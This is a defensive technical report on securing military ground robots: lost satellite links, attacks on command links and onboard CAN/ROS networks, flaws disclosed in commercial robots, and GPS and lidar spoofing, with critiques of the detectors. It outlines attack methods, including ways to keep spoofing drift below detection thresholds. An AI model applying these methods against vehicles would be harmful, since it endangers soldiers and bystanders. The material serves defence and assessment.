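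However, the service can be slow. Pultarova (2025), in *SpaceX Starlink internet isn’t fast enough for Ukraine’s combat robots*, reports that so many terminals were in use near the front that a UGV might get only 10 megabits per second, and that vibration, rain and tree cover made the connection worse. Video at that data rate was too poor for fast driving, so robots travelled at about 10 km/h and took up to two hours to cross the 20 km zone that Russian drones patrol. At the 20 km/h that one Ukrainian entrepreneur wanted, the crossing would take one hour. A carrier can therefore lose its load because of a poor link even if the link never breaks, since the slower crossing gives enemy drones twice as long to find the vehicle.

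The US Navy had a similar problem in April 2025, when Starlink struggled to serve several uncrewed vehicles at once during tests off California, according to heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path*.

An enemy can also attack satellite links. DroneXL's *Russian Jammers Disrupt Crucial Starlink Service* (2024) relays reports that Russian jamming had slowed the service so badly that a drone pilot had to rely on text messages in combat. Janes describes a Russian jamming station, the Zhitel, that interferes with two other satellite services and can find the direction of satellite and cellular devices. A visible antenna can also reveal its users' position. A Ukrainian soldier told Euromaidan Press that Russian satellite antennas need a clear view of the sky, which helps his side spot them and strike the drone pilots or jamming crews nearby.

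### Lost satellite links in Ukraine

Starlink has failed across the front more than once without any enemy action. Kohanets reports in *Global Starlink Failure Temporarily Shuts Down Ukraine’s Military Comms* that a fault in SpaceX's software took the network down for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. Ukrainian units carried out combat missions without video, according to Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*. Another outage hit the whole front line on the morning of 15 September, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline without internet*. These accounts don't mention ground robots. A UGV that relied on Starlink alone would have lost contact with its operator during both outages, but nobody seems to have published how many were affected.

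The clearest evidence of ground robots losing their satellite link concerns Russian forces, who had obtained Starlink terminals through middlemen. In February 2026 SpaceX began to admit only terminals on an approved list, which included Ukraine's and excluded Russia's. Equipment that relied heavily on Starlink, such as ground robots, became much less useful, according to Reporter.gr's Greek news report *Η Ουκρανία περνά ξαφνικά στην επίθεση, με τη βοήθεια του Ίλον Μασκ*.

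Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink* reports that, according to a Ukrainian commander in March, soldiers now accompanied many Russian UGVs, apparently to steer them with handheld controllers. This endangers the people the robots were supposed to protect. The commander inferred the method of control from the soldiers' presence, and he had an interest in describing Russian difficulties. But Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026), which draws on internal Russian military documents, also presents communication as the one problem with these robots that the Russians could not easily fix.

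Losing a command link can also lead to interception. When Russian troops lost Starlink, they relied more on radio, and a Ukrainian specialist quoted by Reporter.gr could then hear their orders, sometimes a day in advance. An unencrypted backup radio could expose a carrier's route in the same way.

SpaceX's approved list is a form of authentication, which can lock out rightful users. Ukraine's 128th Brigade temporarily lost some communications that February, partly because soldiers had entered numbers and codes incorrectly, according to Lidovky.cz's *Výpadek Starlinku ochromil ruské velení. Čelí katastrofě, střílejí po sobě, tvrdí Ukrajinci*. An army should introduce new keys for its carriers well before the vehicles leave for the front.

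In October 2026 Ukraine lost service too, when terminals using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to drop their connection above a certain speed. *Starlink limit hits Ukraine’s drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX* (Marszałkowski, 2026) gives the first reported limit as about 160 km/h and cites later, unconfirmed reports of 60–70 km/h. Even the lowest of these is about six times the speed of the UGVs that Pultarova describes, so the limit alone should not have stopped them. Yet operators of ground robots reported similar restrictions, according to *Tai prilygsta branduoliniam smūgiui*, a Lithuanian news report from tv3.lt, which doesn't explain the discrepancy or mention any vehicle that stopped.

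Ukraine's defence ministry blamed SpaceX for the restriction, but SpaceX's chief, Elon Musk, denied responsibility. Service was back to its earlier speeds by 24 October, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Ukraine reported new speed restrictions, according to the headline of SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026). A squad can't repair this kind of failure, whoever causes it, so its carrier needs a second link that doesn't depend on the same company. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that Ukrainian crews still need backup radios and airborne relays.

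Lost links are only one cause of failure, and perhaps not the main one. One Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, and he blamed Russian drones and rough ground. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones also defeated an attack by 28 armed UGVs in November 2026. These causes can combine with a lost link, because a UGV that stops when it loses its link is an easy target.

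### No confirmed takeover by radio

English-language reporting does not appear to contain a confirmed case of an enemy taking over a military ground robot by radio, in Ukraine or anywhere else. This is weak evidence that it has never happened. An army that lost a vehicle this way would have little reason to announce it, and the attacker would want to keep the method secret so it could use it again. The operator might not realize that the enemy had taken over the vehicle, because a vehicle that stops responding looks much the same to him whether the enemy has jammed or hijacked it.

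Jamming is also easier than taking over a well-protected link, because it needs only enough power in the right place, while a takeover requires a key or a flaw in the radio. Someone assessing a carrier should treat a lost link as a proven danger in combat and a radio takeover as a possible one, especially if the link lacks authentication.

### Detecting altered commands on a military robot

*Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot* (Santoso and Finn, 2024) describes an experimental attack on the commands of a GVR-BOT, a small tracked research robot developed by the US Army. The robot receives commands over Wi-Fi from up to 250 m away. Its components exchange messages through the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that many civilian and military robots use. The robot's version, ROS 1, did not encrypt messages and did little to check where they came from.

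In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker gets between two parties and can read, change or block what passes between them. Santoso and Finn did this between the component that received the operator's commands and the component that controlled the robot's movement, replacing the commands with unrelated data from elsewhere in the robot. The operator's signal still reached the robot, but the robot stopped obeying it, so the attack disabled the robot without hijacking it. Santoso and Finn argue that an attacker could use the same method to send false steering commands, but do not report testing this.

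To build a detector, they then recorded 33 measurements every tenth of a second for ten minutes, including battery voltage, motor temperature, the speed the operator commanded and the speed the robot reached. The attack began about halfway through. They turned short stretches of the recording into small images and trained a convolutional neural network, a type of machine-learning model often used to recognise pictures, to label each stretch as normal or under attack. They used half the data for training and half for testing. In some versions, a voting filter accepted a result only after three identical labels in a row.

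| Detector | Data per label | Attacked stretches detected | Normal stretches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.1 s | 100% | 3.6% |
| Neural network with voting filter | 0.1 s | 100% | 1.6% |
| Neural network with voting filter | 0.5 s | 100% | 0% |
| Bag-of-features (an older image-recognition method) | 0.1 s | 94% | 5.0% |
| Support vector machine (an older classification method) | 0.1 s | 100% | 15.5% |

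The neural network did better than the older methods, but it still raised false alarms often. At ten labels a second, an error rate of 3.6% means a wrong label about every three seconds of normal driving. If each one stopped the vehicle, the detector itself would disable the carrier.

The result of 0% is more encouraging, but it rests on very little data. Five minutes of normal driving contain only 600 half-second stretches. Even if all 600 had been in the test, a true error rate of up to about 0.5% could have produced no errors. At two labels a second, that rate would mean about 36 wrong labels an hour.

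Another weakness of the design is that the network may have learned partly to distinguish the later part of the recording from the earlier part. The attack came in the second half, when the battery was lower and the motors had been running for longer, and the network's inputs included battery level and motor temperature. A long recording with no attack would have tested this, but Santoso and Finn do not report one. They also tested only one type of robot and one attack, which the training data already included. An attack that made the robot move smoothly in the wrong direction would leave a different pattern from one that made it ignore its operator.

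The paper reports how accurately the software recognises an attack, but does not show the software restoring control to the operator. The university's press release overstated this result, announcing that the algorithm was "99% successful in preventing a malicious attack" (UniSA, 2023).

A simpler detector looks for the intruder instead of the effect on the robot. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation*, an attacker diverted the traffic between a laboratory robot and its controller through his own computer. Monitoring software compared the network's addresses with a trusted list and detected the change within seconds in all ten trials. Ten trials are too few to establish a reliable rate, since a detector that catches only 75% of attacks would catch all ten in about one of every 18 such sets of trials. The delay also matters, because a carrier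 at 10 km/h covers more than 8 metres in three seconds, which may be enough to put it in a ditch.

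## Protecting the software and electronics inside the vehicle

An attacker who controls one component inside the vehicle can send false messages to the others without using the command link, so encrypting the operator's radio won't stop those messages. The vehicle may brake or lose power while its operator is sending valid commands.

### How onboard components exchange messages

In ROS, each program is a node, and nodes exchange messages through named channels called topics. When a node publishes a message on a topic, every node subscribed to that topic receives it. A lidar node, for instance, might publish distances that both the planner and the operator's display use. Engineers can therefore add a sensor without rewriting the other software. But a subscriber may also act on any message that arrives on the right topic, whoever sent it.

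Unlike ROS 1, ROS 2 has built-in functions that can authenticate nodes, encrypt messages and restrict each node to certain topics, but engineers have to set them up. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a review of research relevant to four-legged robots, reports that many teams skip this work, which involves creating an identity certificate for every component and writing files that list what each one may do.

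The electronic controllers for a vehicle's motors, brakes and steering usually share a data bus, a set of wires that carries messages between them. The most common type is the Controller Area Network (CAN), which Bosch released in 1986. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, explains that any controller can transmit when the wires are free. Each message carries a number that identifies it and sets its priority, and if two controllers transmit at once, the message with the higher priority goes first. Nothing in the message proves who sent it. *Cyberattack Defense Through Digital Fingerprinting, Detection Algorithms, and Bus Segmentation* (Wolford, Westrick and Moldenhauer, 2021) adds that a receiver can't tell whether someone has altered the message.

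One of the key findings of Bates's thesis is that when every system shares one bus, a minor component can give an attacker a way to reach the safety-critical ones. If a carrier's headlamps and brakes shared a bus, for example, a compromised headlamp controller could send a message with the same number as the drive computer's brake commands, and the brakes would respond to it.

According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *The CAN Bus*, armoured vehicles widely use MilCAN A, a military version of CAN whose message format resembles that of J1939, the standard for trucks and other heavy vehicles. *Expanding the Attack Scenarios of SAE J1939* (2024) describes how researchers attacked J1939 on tractors and school buses, targeting the instrument panel, the powertrain and the retarder (an auxiliary brake). The similar format is a reason to test military vehicles for the same weakness, but doesn't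 prove that they have it.

### The Norwegian tests on a THeMIS

The best public evidence on a military UGV comes from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI). In *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles* (2022), Kaasen, Grov and colleagues attacked a real THeMIS to which FFI had added cameras, lidar and software for autonomous driving. One onboard computer ran Milrem's software, which controlled the motors and communicated with the operator's handheld controller. A second ran FFI's sensors and autonomous software, and sent drive commands to Milrem's computer over ROS 2.

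Kaasen and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled a component inside the vehicle. They did not study how an attacker would gain that control, so their results show what an attacker could do with it but not how likely an enemy is to get it. They first tested the attacks in a simulator, because some could break the vehicle. Then they connected a computer to the real vehicle's internal network and repeated some of the attacks.

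| Attack | Effect in the simulator | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding the network with fake data | Long delays made the vehicle uncontrollable until the attack ended | Video froze, status reports stopped and the handheld controller lost its connection |
| Flooding it with ROS 2 messages | No particular effect | The lights went on and off, but the vehicle stayed controllable |
| False generator messages | High-voltage power went off, and the generator later stuck in its warm-up phase | The generator shut down and restarted repeatedly |
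| False emergency-stop messages | The vehicle stopped and lost high-voltage power | The vehicle stopped at once, and the operator lost control until a reset |
| False brake messages | The brakes changed state | The vehicle stopped at once |

In the network flood, the handheld controller lost its connection when the delay reached 1.7 seconds. At its top speed of 20 km/h, the vehicle would travel more than 9 metres in that time. The video froze on its last frame, which is more dangerous than a blank screen because a still picture of a clear track looks much like a live one. A running clock on the operator's display would make the freeze obvious.

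The flood started inside the vehicle but disrupted the radio connection, which the researchers had identified as the network's bottleneck. To an operator this would look like jamming, and he might send the vehicle out again as soon as the connection returned, without suspecting one of the carrier's own components. Video and status reports did return when the attack stopped, but the experiments also had unexpected side effects that required a restart.

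Some of the vehicle's safety mechanisms worked. Kaasen and colleagues had suspected that the motors might drive against the locked brakes and damage them, but Milrem's software ignored all drive commands while the brakes were on. After a false emergency stop, the vehicle needed a deliberate reset before it would drive again. These mechanisms protect the vehicle and anyone near it, but they don't prevent an enemy from stopping it. The generator had less protection, and the researchers ended their attack on it before it could damage the generator or its relays.

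These tests showed that an attacker could disable the vehicle, but not that he could hijack it. Kaasen and colleagues also list false drive commands and a mode that overrides the emergency stop, but do not report trying either on the vehicle. They warn that an attacker could release the brakes the same way he applied them, and that the vehicle might then move uncontrollably.

ROS 2's security functions were off during the tests because Milrem's software restrictions prevented FFI from turning them on. Kaasen and colleagues expected most of their attacks to work even with the functions on, since a trusted component already holds the keys it needs. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) later supported this with a laboratory robot arm, on which ROS 2's message security did not stop a compromised program.

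### How an attacker gets inside

**Suppliers.** Robot builders rarely write all their own software. Shen and colleagues counted 74.7 million downloads of ready-made ROS software packages. About 7.6 million of these (10%) were of roughly 4,400 packages from outside the main verified publishers. They did not find that these packages were malicious, but a builder who uses one is relying on a stranger's work. Attackers can also tamper with security tools. Sabouri describes a 2025 demonstration in which an altered version of the tool that creates ROS 2's security keys secretly sent those keys to an attacker, so a team using it could lose its keys even if it configured everything correctly.

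**Updates.** One malicious update can reach a whole fleet. In February 2026, *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record in the US National Vulnerability Database, disclosed that an unauthorised person could alter updates for robots made by the Chinese company Unitree and the robots would still accept them. The flaw appeared to affect every model the company then sold. At the time, nobody had publicly documented a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge, so an attacker would still have needed to trick the owner or find another flaw.

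**Maintenance ports.** Mechanics plug a diagnostic tool into a vehicle to read its faults. On many CAN vehicles, the same connection also lets them rewrite a controller's software or switch off some of its functions. Serag and colleagues note that brief access during routine service is enough to attach a malicious device, which may have its own radio. Kaasen and colleagues consider attacks through workshop repairs "not very relevant in a military setting". That seems too optimistic for a carrier that needs regular repair, especially if civilian contractors do some of the work.

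**Captured vehicles.** If a captured vehicle returns to base with malicious software, as in Bates's scenario, the workshop could spread it, for example through a laptop that a mechanic connects to the recovered carrier and then to the next vehicle. An army should keep a recovered carrier away from other vehicles and shared tools until specialists have reinstalled its software from a trusted copy. They also have to look for added hardware, which reinstallation won't remove. During this work the carrier is out of service, and the squad has to carry its own loads again.

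### Flaws in robots that armed forces and police use

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by the American company Ghost Robotics, guards perimeters and scouts for US and allied forces. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), published in October 2025 by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes three flaws in the robot. The most serious let an outsider imitate the operator's tablet and take full control. Another flaw was that the robot's physical connectors accepted any device without authentication, and its ROS 2 software also ran without authentication by default. Someone with brief physical access could leave a device connected and use it to enter the network later. Researchers also found login details stored in the operator's app.

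In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) listed three more flaws. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch its cameras and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. An attacker could also join an operator's session unnoticed, or disconnect the operator and keep him from regaining control.

INCIBE reported no fix for either set of confirmed flaws when it published them, and it recorded no exploitation. The notices don't cover how military customers set up their robots, and an army may add its own protections. But a buyer can't assume that a robot has basic authentication just because soldiers already use it.

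IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found a flaw in the wireless set-up function of several Unitree models that gave an attacker complete control. A compromised robot could then automatically take over others nearby. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing one of the affected models, and Makris said the police ignored the researchers' attempts to warn them. An attack can therefore spread through a fleet without a workshop laptop, although nobody has reported this happening among robots in service.

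Unitree announced on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes. The disclosure about its updates followed five months later, along with NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), which concerns the Unitree Go2. Several versions of that robot's software did not check who had sent certain internal messages, so someone on the same network could store a program on the robot that would survive a restart. An army that checks only whether the maker has fixed the last published flaw may miss the next one of the same kind.

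Sabouri scores commercial four-legged robots out of 10 for security, using public documents and disclosed flaws but no new testing. Boston Dynamics' Spot gets 8.8, while the Vision 60 and Unitree's robots both get 2.2. ANYmal, a Swiss industrial robot, scores 7.2 even though its maker publishes hardly any details of its security, and Sabouri marks his confidence in that score as low. A secretive maker's robot may score well only because nobody has looked for flaws in it, but a poor score is still a good reason to ask the maker hard questions.

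### Removing parts and separating networks

The simplest defence is to remove whatever the carrier doesn't need, such as Bluetooth, unused connectors and spare software packages, so that attackers can't use them to get in. This makes some work less convenient. Without a wireless diagnostic connection, for example, a mechanic has to go to the vehicle and plug in a cable. Removal also doesn't protect the parts that the carrier needs, such as its brake controller.

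The owner may not be able to remove a part. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, advised Unitree's customers to turn off Bluetooth and use only isolated Wi-Fi networks, but he told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." FFI also couldn't turn on the security functions in Milrem's software. The purchase contract should therefore give an army the right to change these settings.

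Separating networks limits what an attacker can reach from a part he controls. The designer puts non-essential equipment on one network and the brakes, steering and motors on another. A gateway between them passes only the messages on an approved list. In the headlamp example, the gateway would discard a brake command from the lighting network. The separation requires extra hardware and wiring, adds a small delay and gives the army another device to protect and update.

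The gateway can't block a false message of a type that it has to let through. FFI's THeMIS already had separate computers for autonomous driving and motor control, but the autonomous software had to send drive and brake commands to the motor-control computer to drive the vehicle. An attacker who controls the component that sends those commands can send false ones over the same approved route.

### Signing messages and updates

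Onboard components can authenticate their messages much as an operator's controller does. A device plugged into a maintenance port then can't pass as the drive computer, because it lacks the key.

Authentication takes time, however. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured the delay in a medical system that uses the same type of messaging as ROS 2. On a wired network, security added the most delay to small messages, because every message needs the same fixed processing however little data it contains. Brake and steering commands are small and urgent, so the delay may matter most for them. Older data buses also leave little room for an authentication code, since a standard CAN message holds at most 8 bytes of data.

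Each update needs a digital signature, which the manufacturer creates with a private key that never leaves its premises. The vehicle checks the signature with a matching public key. An enemy who takes apart a captured carrier finds only the public key, which he can't use to sign updates. Unitree's robots lacked this protection, because attackers could obtain the key material that protected the updates. According to Sabouri, each Spot robot has signed software and its own encryption key, so losing one should not expose the others.

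For as long as the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer has to guard the private key it uses to sign software updates. If it loses the key, it can no longer issue updates that the vehicles will accept, and an enemy who steals the key can sign his own. A signature proves only where an update came from, so a supplier whose workshop has been compromised can sign malicious software without knowing it. The vehicles should also reject old updates, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a genuine version with a known flaw.

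Flooding is another gap, because unsigned messages take up space on the network even if receivers reject them. On a CAN bus, a component that constantly sends high-priority messages can keep the others from transmitting. Of the 107 papers Serag and colleagues counted as contributing to defence, 88 dealt mainly with false or altered messages and only five with keeping the bus available. They also examined three newer types of bus and concluded that most of CAN's weaknesses carry over, because those weaknesses come from sharing a single channel or from the way vehicles work. Replacing the bus would be expensive and wouldn't remove the problem.

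### Limiting each component's permissions

Engineers can use ROS 2's access control to let a camera publish images and nothing else. An attacker who takes over the camera can still falsify its images, but he can't use it to control the brakes or shut down the generator.

Someone has to write these permissions for every component and revise them whenever the software changes. A permission that is too narrow may block a genuine message during a mission, so engineers under pressure are tempted to allow everything. Withdrawing a permission can also fail. Sabouri cites a 2022 study that found design flaws in ROS 2's security tools, one of which let a component keep its access after its certificate was revoked. An army that withdraws a suspect component's permissions should check that the vehicle rejects messages from that component.

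The THeMIS tests show a limit of permissions, because the component that passed on drive commands was also allowed to control the brakes, the generator and the emergency stop. Permissions would have protected these systems against a compromised camera, but not against that component. Designers could limit what the component can do, for example by letting it apply the brakes but not release them after an emergency stop. A soldier would then have to release them by hand, which is more dangerous under fire than on a training ground. This suggestion is based only on reasoning, and Kaasen and colleagues did not test it.

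### Detecting anomalies

An attacker who controls a trusted component can send messages with valid signatures and permissions. Software may still detect that the messages are unusual, for example when the brakes receive far more commands than in normal driving.

Kaasen and colleagues tried this with about 317,000 malicious data packets and 18,000 normal ones that they captured during simulated attacks. They used 70% of the packets to train a decision tree, a model that sorts data through a series of simple questions, and tested it on the rest. It missed fewer than 1% of the malicious packets but wrongly flagged about 5% of the normal ones.

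In real service nearly all the traffic would be normal, so even with a 5% error rate, most alarms could be false. Suppose one packet in 1,000 is malicious. Among 100,000 packets, the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 malicious ones and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real.

Kaasen and colleagues also trained detectors on normal traffic alone, to learn where packets usually go and flag unlikely routes. These detectors reached 99% accuracy, but malicious packets made up about 95% of the captured data. If the test had the same mixture, a detector that labelled every packet malicious would have been right 95% of the time. The researchers presented the work only as a sign that detection is feasible, and thought more realistic traffic would probably weaken the results considerably.

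Unfamiliar attacks are harder to detect. *Securing Swarms* (2025) describes an earlier study of simulated flooding attacks on ROS 2, in which a model trained on labelled examples reached 97% accuracy and one trained without labels reached 64%. An army can only label the kinds of attack it has thought of, and an enemy may use a different kind. Research on heavy vehicles is also scarce. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025) found few recent studies on vehicles that use J1939.

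*Hidden Vulnerabilities* (Correnti, Lospinoso and colleagues, 2019) warned that the US military had no unified way to detect and prevent intrusions on its existing weapons. In September 2021 the US Army tested an intrusion-detection device called the Bus Defender on the data bus of a ground combat vehicle at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. According to DVIDS's *GVSC Cyber Cyclone demonstrates ground vehicle cyber resiliency*, an Army account, simulated attacks triggered from a distance posed significant threats to the unprotected vehicle, but with the device installed it withstood the same attacks and kept all its functions. The account does not give the number of attacks or false alarms, and repeating the same attacks doesn't show how the device would handle new ones.

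A detector can also block messages, as the Bus Defender does. Wolford and colleagues propose dividing the bus into segments and removing suspicious messages as they pass from one segment to another. This can stop an attack before it reaches the brakes, but the detector may mistakenly delete a genuine order to stop.

Kaasen and colleagues expect that the hardest part of automatic defence will be choosing the right response. The vehicle could ignore a sensor, reject certain messages, abandon the mission or do nothing, and the best choice depends on where it is and what it is carrying. If every alarm stops the vehicle, an enemy can disable it just by setting off an alarm. If an alarm near the front is doubtful, the vehicle should probably warn the operator, save the evidence and keep moving.

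## Checking what the vehicle's sensors report

A digital signature can prove that a measurement came from the vehicle's own lidar, but not that the measurement is correct. If an enemy transmits false satellite signals or aims a laser at the lidar, the affected sensor produces false data and sends it as usual. The vehicle can detect this only by comparing the data with its other sensors' measurements and by checking whether the data implies movement that is physically possible for a ground vehicle.

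Xu, Han and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on deceiving the sensors of cars, drones and automated factory vehicles in *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022). An attacker who gradually shifts a false position can lead the vehicle to a destination he chooses. False data about the surroundings can make the vehicle brake for a nonexistent obstacle. Xu and colleagues identified 103 routes by which false sensor data could cause a harmful action, only 26 of which earlier researchers had demonstrated. A test that repeats only the published attacks therefore covers about a quarter of these routes.

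### Jamming and spoofing satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from how long signals from several satellites take to arrive. These signals travel about 20,000 km and are very weak when they reach the ground, so a jammer needs little power to block their reception. A jammed receiver usually gives no position, which the vehicle can easily detect, but a spoofed receiver gives a wrong position that looks normal.

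Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of who sent them. Xu and colleagues describe how a spoofer transmits stronger imitations of the real signals until the receiver locks on to them, then alters them to shift the calculated position. In one demonstration they cite, a pen-sized device that cost $223 worked from 40 m away. Knowing where to send the vehicle may be harder. According to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), a spoofer often needs to know the target's location, route and destination. An enemy watching a carrier from a drone would still have to guess where it is going.

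*Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (Clements, Yoder and Humphreys, 2022) mentions a test in which the company Regulus Cyber spoofed a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot. The spoofing made the car suddenly slow and veer off the main road.

A carrier can also measure its movement without satellite signals. Wheel sensors count turns to give the distance travelled, but they are wrong when the wheels slip. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which software adds up into a path. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) points out that satellite spoofing does not affect inertial sensors, so a disagreement between this path and the satellite position is a sign of an attack. However, the sensors' small errors accumulate, and the path becomes unreliable if nothing corrects it. Cameras can track how the ground moves from one image to the next if there is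 enough light and the ground has visible features.

Armies can also use encrypted satellite signals, which an enemy can't convincingly imitate without the secret key. The enemy can still jam these signals, as on the command link, and may be able to record and replay them. Even a short delay in the replayed signal shifts the position the receiver calculates. A carrier with a military receiver is much harder to spoof than one with a civilian receiver, but it still needs its wheel and inertial sensors for when it loses the signal.

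### A worked consistency check

Suppose that over ten seconds a carrier's satellite receiver gives a distance of 40 m, with an uncertainty of 3 m, while its wheel sensors give 25 m, with an uncertainty of 1 m. The uncertainties are standard deviations, so about two-thirds of errors should be smaller than the stated figure and about 95% smaller than twice that figure. If the errors of the two sensors are independent, their squares add up:

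gap = 40 − 25 = 15 m

expected spread of the gap = √(3² + 1²) = √10 ≈ 3.2 m

15 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 4.7 standard deviations

If the errors follow a normal distribution, sensors that are not being spoofed would produce a gap this large less than once in 400,000 checks. The software should reject the satellite distance and continue with the distance measured from the wheels.

The check proves only that one of the two sensors is wrong. Here the wheel sensor is more likely to be right, because spinning wheels register more distance than the vehicle covers, and these registered less than the other sensor did. But a carrier that slid down a wet bank with its wheels nearly locked could produce the same difference without enemy interference. Over ten seconds, an inertial sensor could usually show which reading is wrong.

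The software has to discard the bad measurement before it combines the rest. Standard methods weight each measurement by the inverse square of its uncertainty, so if the bad one is included, the combined distance in this example is 26.5 m, which is 1.5 m more than the wheels alone give. If the same thing happened every ten seconds, the carrier's estimate would be wrong by 90 m after ten minutes.

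With a rejection threshold of three standard deviations and a check every ten seconds, ordinary errors would cause a false alarm about once an hour. A threshold of five would reduce this to about once every 200 days of driving, but the 15 m gap would no longer trigger an alarm.

### Why slow errors need longer checks

A spoofer can stay below any threshold for a single check by adding error slowly. If he adds 1 m to the satellite distance every ten seconds, each gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, which looks like ordinary noise.

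After 25 intervals, or about four minutes, the false distance has grown to 25 m. The satellite uncertainty is still about 3 m, because each position is calculated afresh. If the wheels' errors are random, they partly cancel, so their total uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of intervals, to 5 m. The expected spread is √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8 m, so the 25 m gap is 4.3 standard deviations. A vehicle should therefore run several checks at once, some over short periods to catch jumps quickly and others over long periods to catch drift.

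This calculation overstates the accuracy of the wheel measurements. A worn tyre causes an error in the same direction every time, and a steady error of 4% would produce the same 25 m gap. The software would then either raise false alarms or need a tolerance so wide that it could miss spoofing. An army can reduce the problem by driving the carrier over a measured distance before a mission, though soft ground may change the error again.

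Published detection times vary widely. Clements and colleagues cite one earlier method that took 15 seconds to detect a false position drifting at 5 m per second, by which time the error would be 75 m. Another, which used cheap inertial sensors, took three minutes. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* describes a more recent method by Kujur and colleagues that adds up small disagreements and can detect deviations of a few centimetres in less than a minute.

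Clements and colleagues' own method uses bumps in the road. When a wheel hits a bump, the antenna rises by a few centimetres, and both the inertial sensor and a very precise satellite receiver register the movement. A spoofer can't predict each bump, so the false signals don't include this movement. On data from a car driven around Austin, Texas, the method detected attacks within two seconds. The researchers designed these attacks to be as hard to detect as possible, but added them to the recordings by computer rather than transmitting false signals at a moving car.

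Rough ground might make this method work better, since a carrier on a forest track moves up and down far more than a car on a street. But the method needs data from a fixed reference station, which a squad at the front may not have. Reflections from tall buildings made the signals harder to interpret in Austin, and a dense tree canopy could well do the same.

### False and hidden objects in lidar data

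A lidar calculates distance from the time its laser pulses take to return. An attacker with his own laser can send pulses that the lidar registers as reflections from an object that isn't there. He can also send so many pulses that the true reflections are lost and a real object disappears from the data.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic experiments. On a straight, flat private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. A roadside device found the lidar automatically and aimed lasers at it from up to 110 m away. At speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 m away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h. The attackers had to know the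 lidar's height, but did not have to match the timing of its pulses.

In that test the software had no control over the car, so Sato and colleagues attacked a small self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car, but during the attack it hit the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that existed only in the lidar data, and stayed there until the attack ended. Creating the false wall required exact knowledge of the lidar's scanning pattern. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses to avoid interfering with one another, which prevents the false wall but not the attack that hides objects.

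Some lidars also mark their pulses so that they can recognise their own reflections. Against two such models, the older hiding attack removed about 20% of the points at best, while an improved version removed 96% or more in the laboratory. That version needed some knowledge of the lidar's scanning pattern. On the road, it always hid the pedestrian at 50 to 70 m. At 20 to 30 m, however, the detection software found the pedestrian in only 49% of measurements without an attack, so the reported success rate of 50% at 60 km/h is weak evidence that the attack worked at that range.

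Against a carrier, the false wall may be the more useful attack, since it stops the vehicle without anyone standing in front of it. But the attacker needs expensive equipment and a clear view, and an enemy 100 m from a squad usually has simpler options. The attack would make more sense beside a supply track that carriers use without an escort.

A lidar can also reveal a vehicle's position. In the experiments, the roadside device located lidars by their own infrared light from 100 m or more, and an enemy with a suitable camera could find a carrier at night in the same way. Turning the lidar off while the carrier waits would help, but the carrier needs it to drive.

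Mirrors, like lasers, can deceive a lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's pulses, which created phantom obstacles or concealed real objects. The mirrors disrupted Autoware's object detection and triggered hazardous driving. The attack needs no electronics, so an enemy could place a mirror and leave.

### Shifting the position that lidar gives

A vehicle without satellite navigation can also estimate its position by lidar. It compares each scan with the one before and calculates the movement that would explain the difference. If false points make a wall seem to come closer, the software may calculate that the vehicle has moved.

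In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used this effect by making a false surface move back and forth. They first simulated attackers at 100 places along each of three recorded routes, and counted an attack as successful if it produced a position error of at least 3 m. The moving surface succeeded in 87.2% of cases, against 22.8% for a stationary one. They then attacked a real lidar on a small wheeled rig indoors, with a success rate of nearly 100% against three positioning programs. They ran each recording through the software 100 times with different random starting conditions, so this rate shows how reliably the false data misled the software, not how often separate attacks would work.

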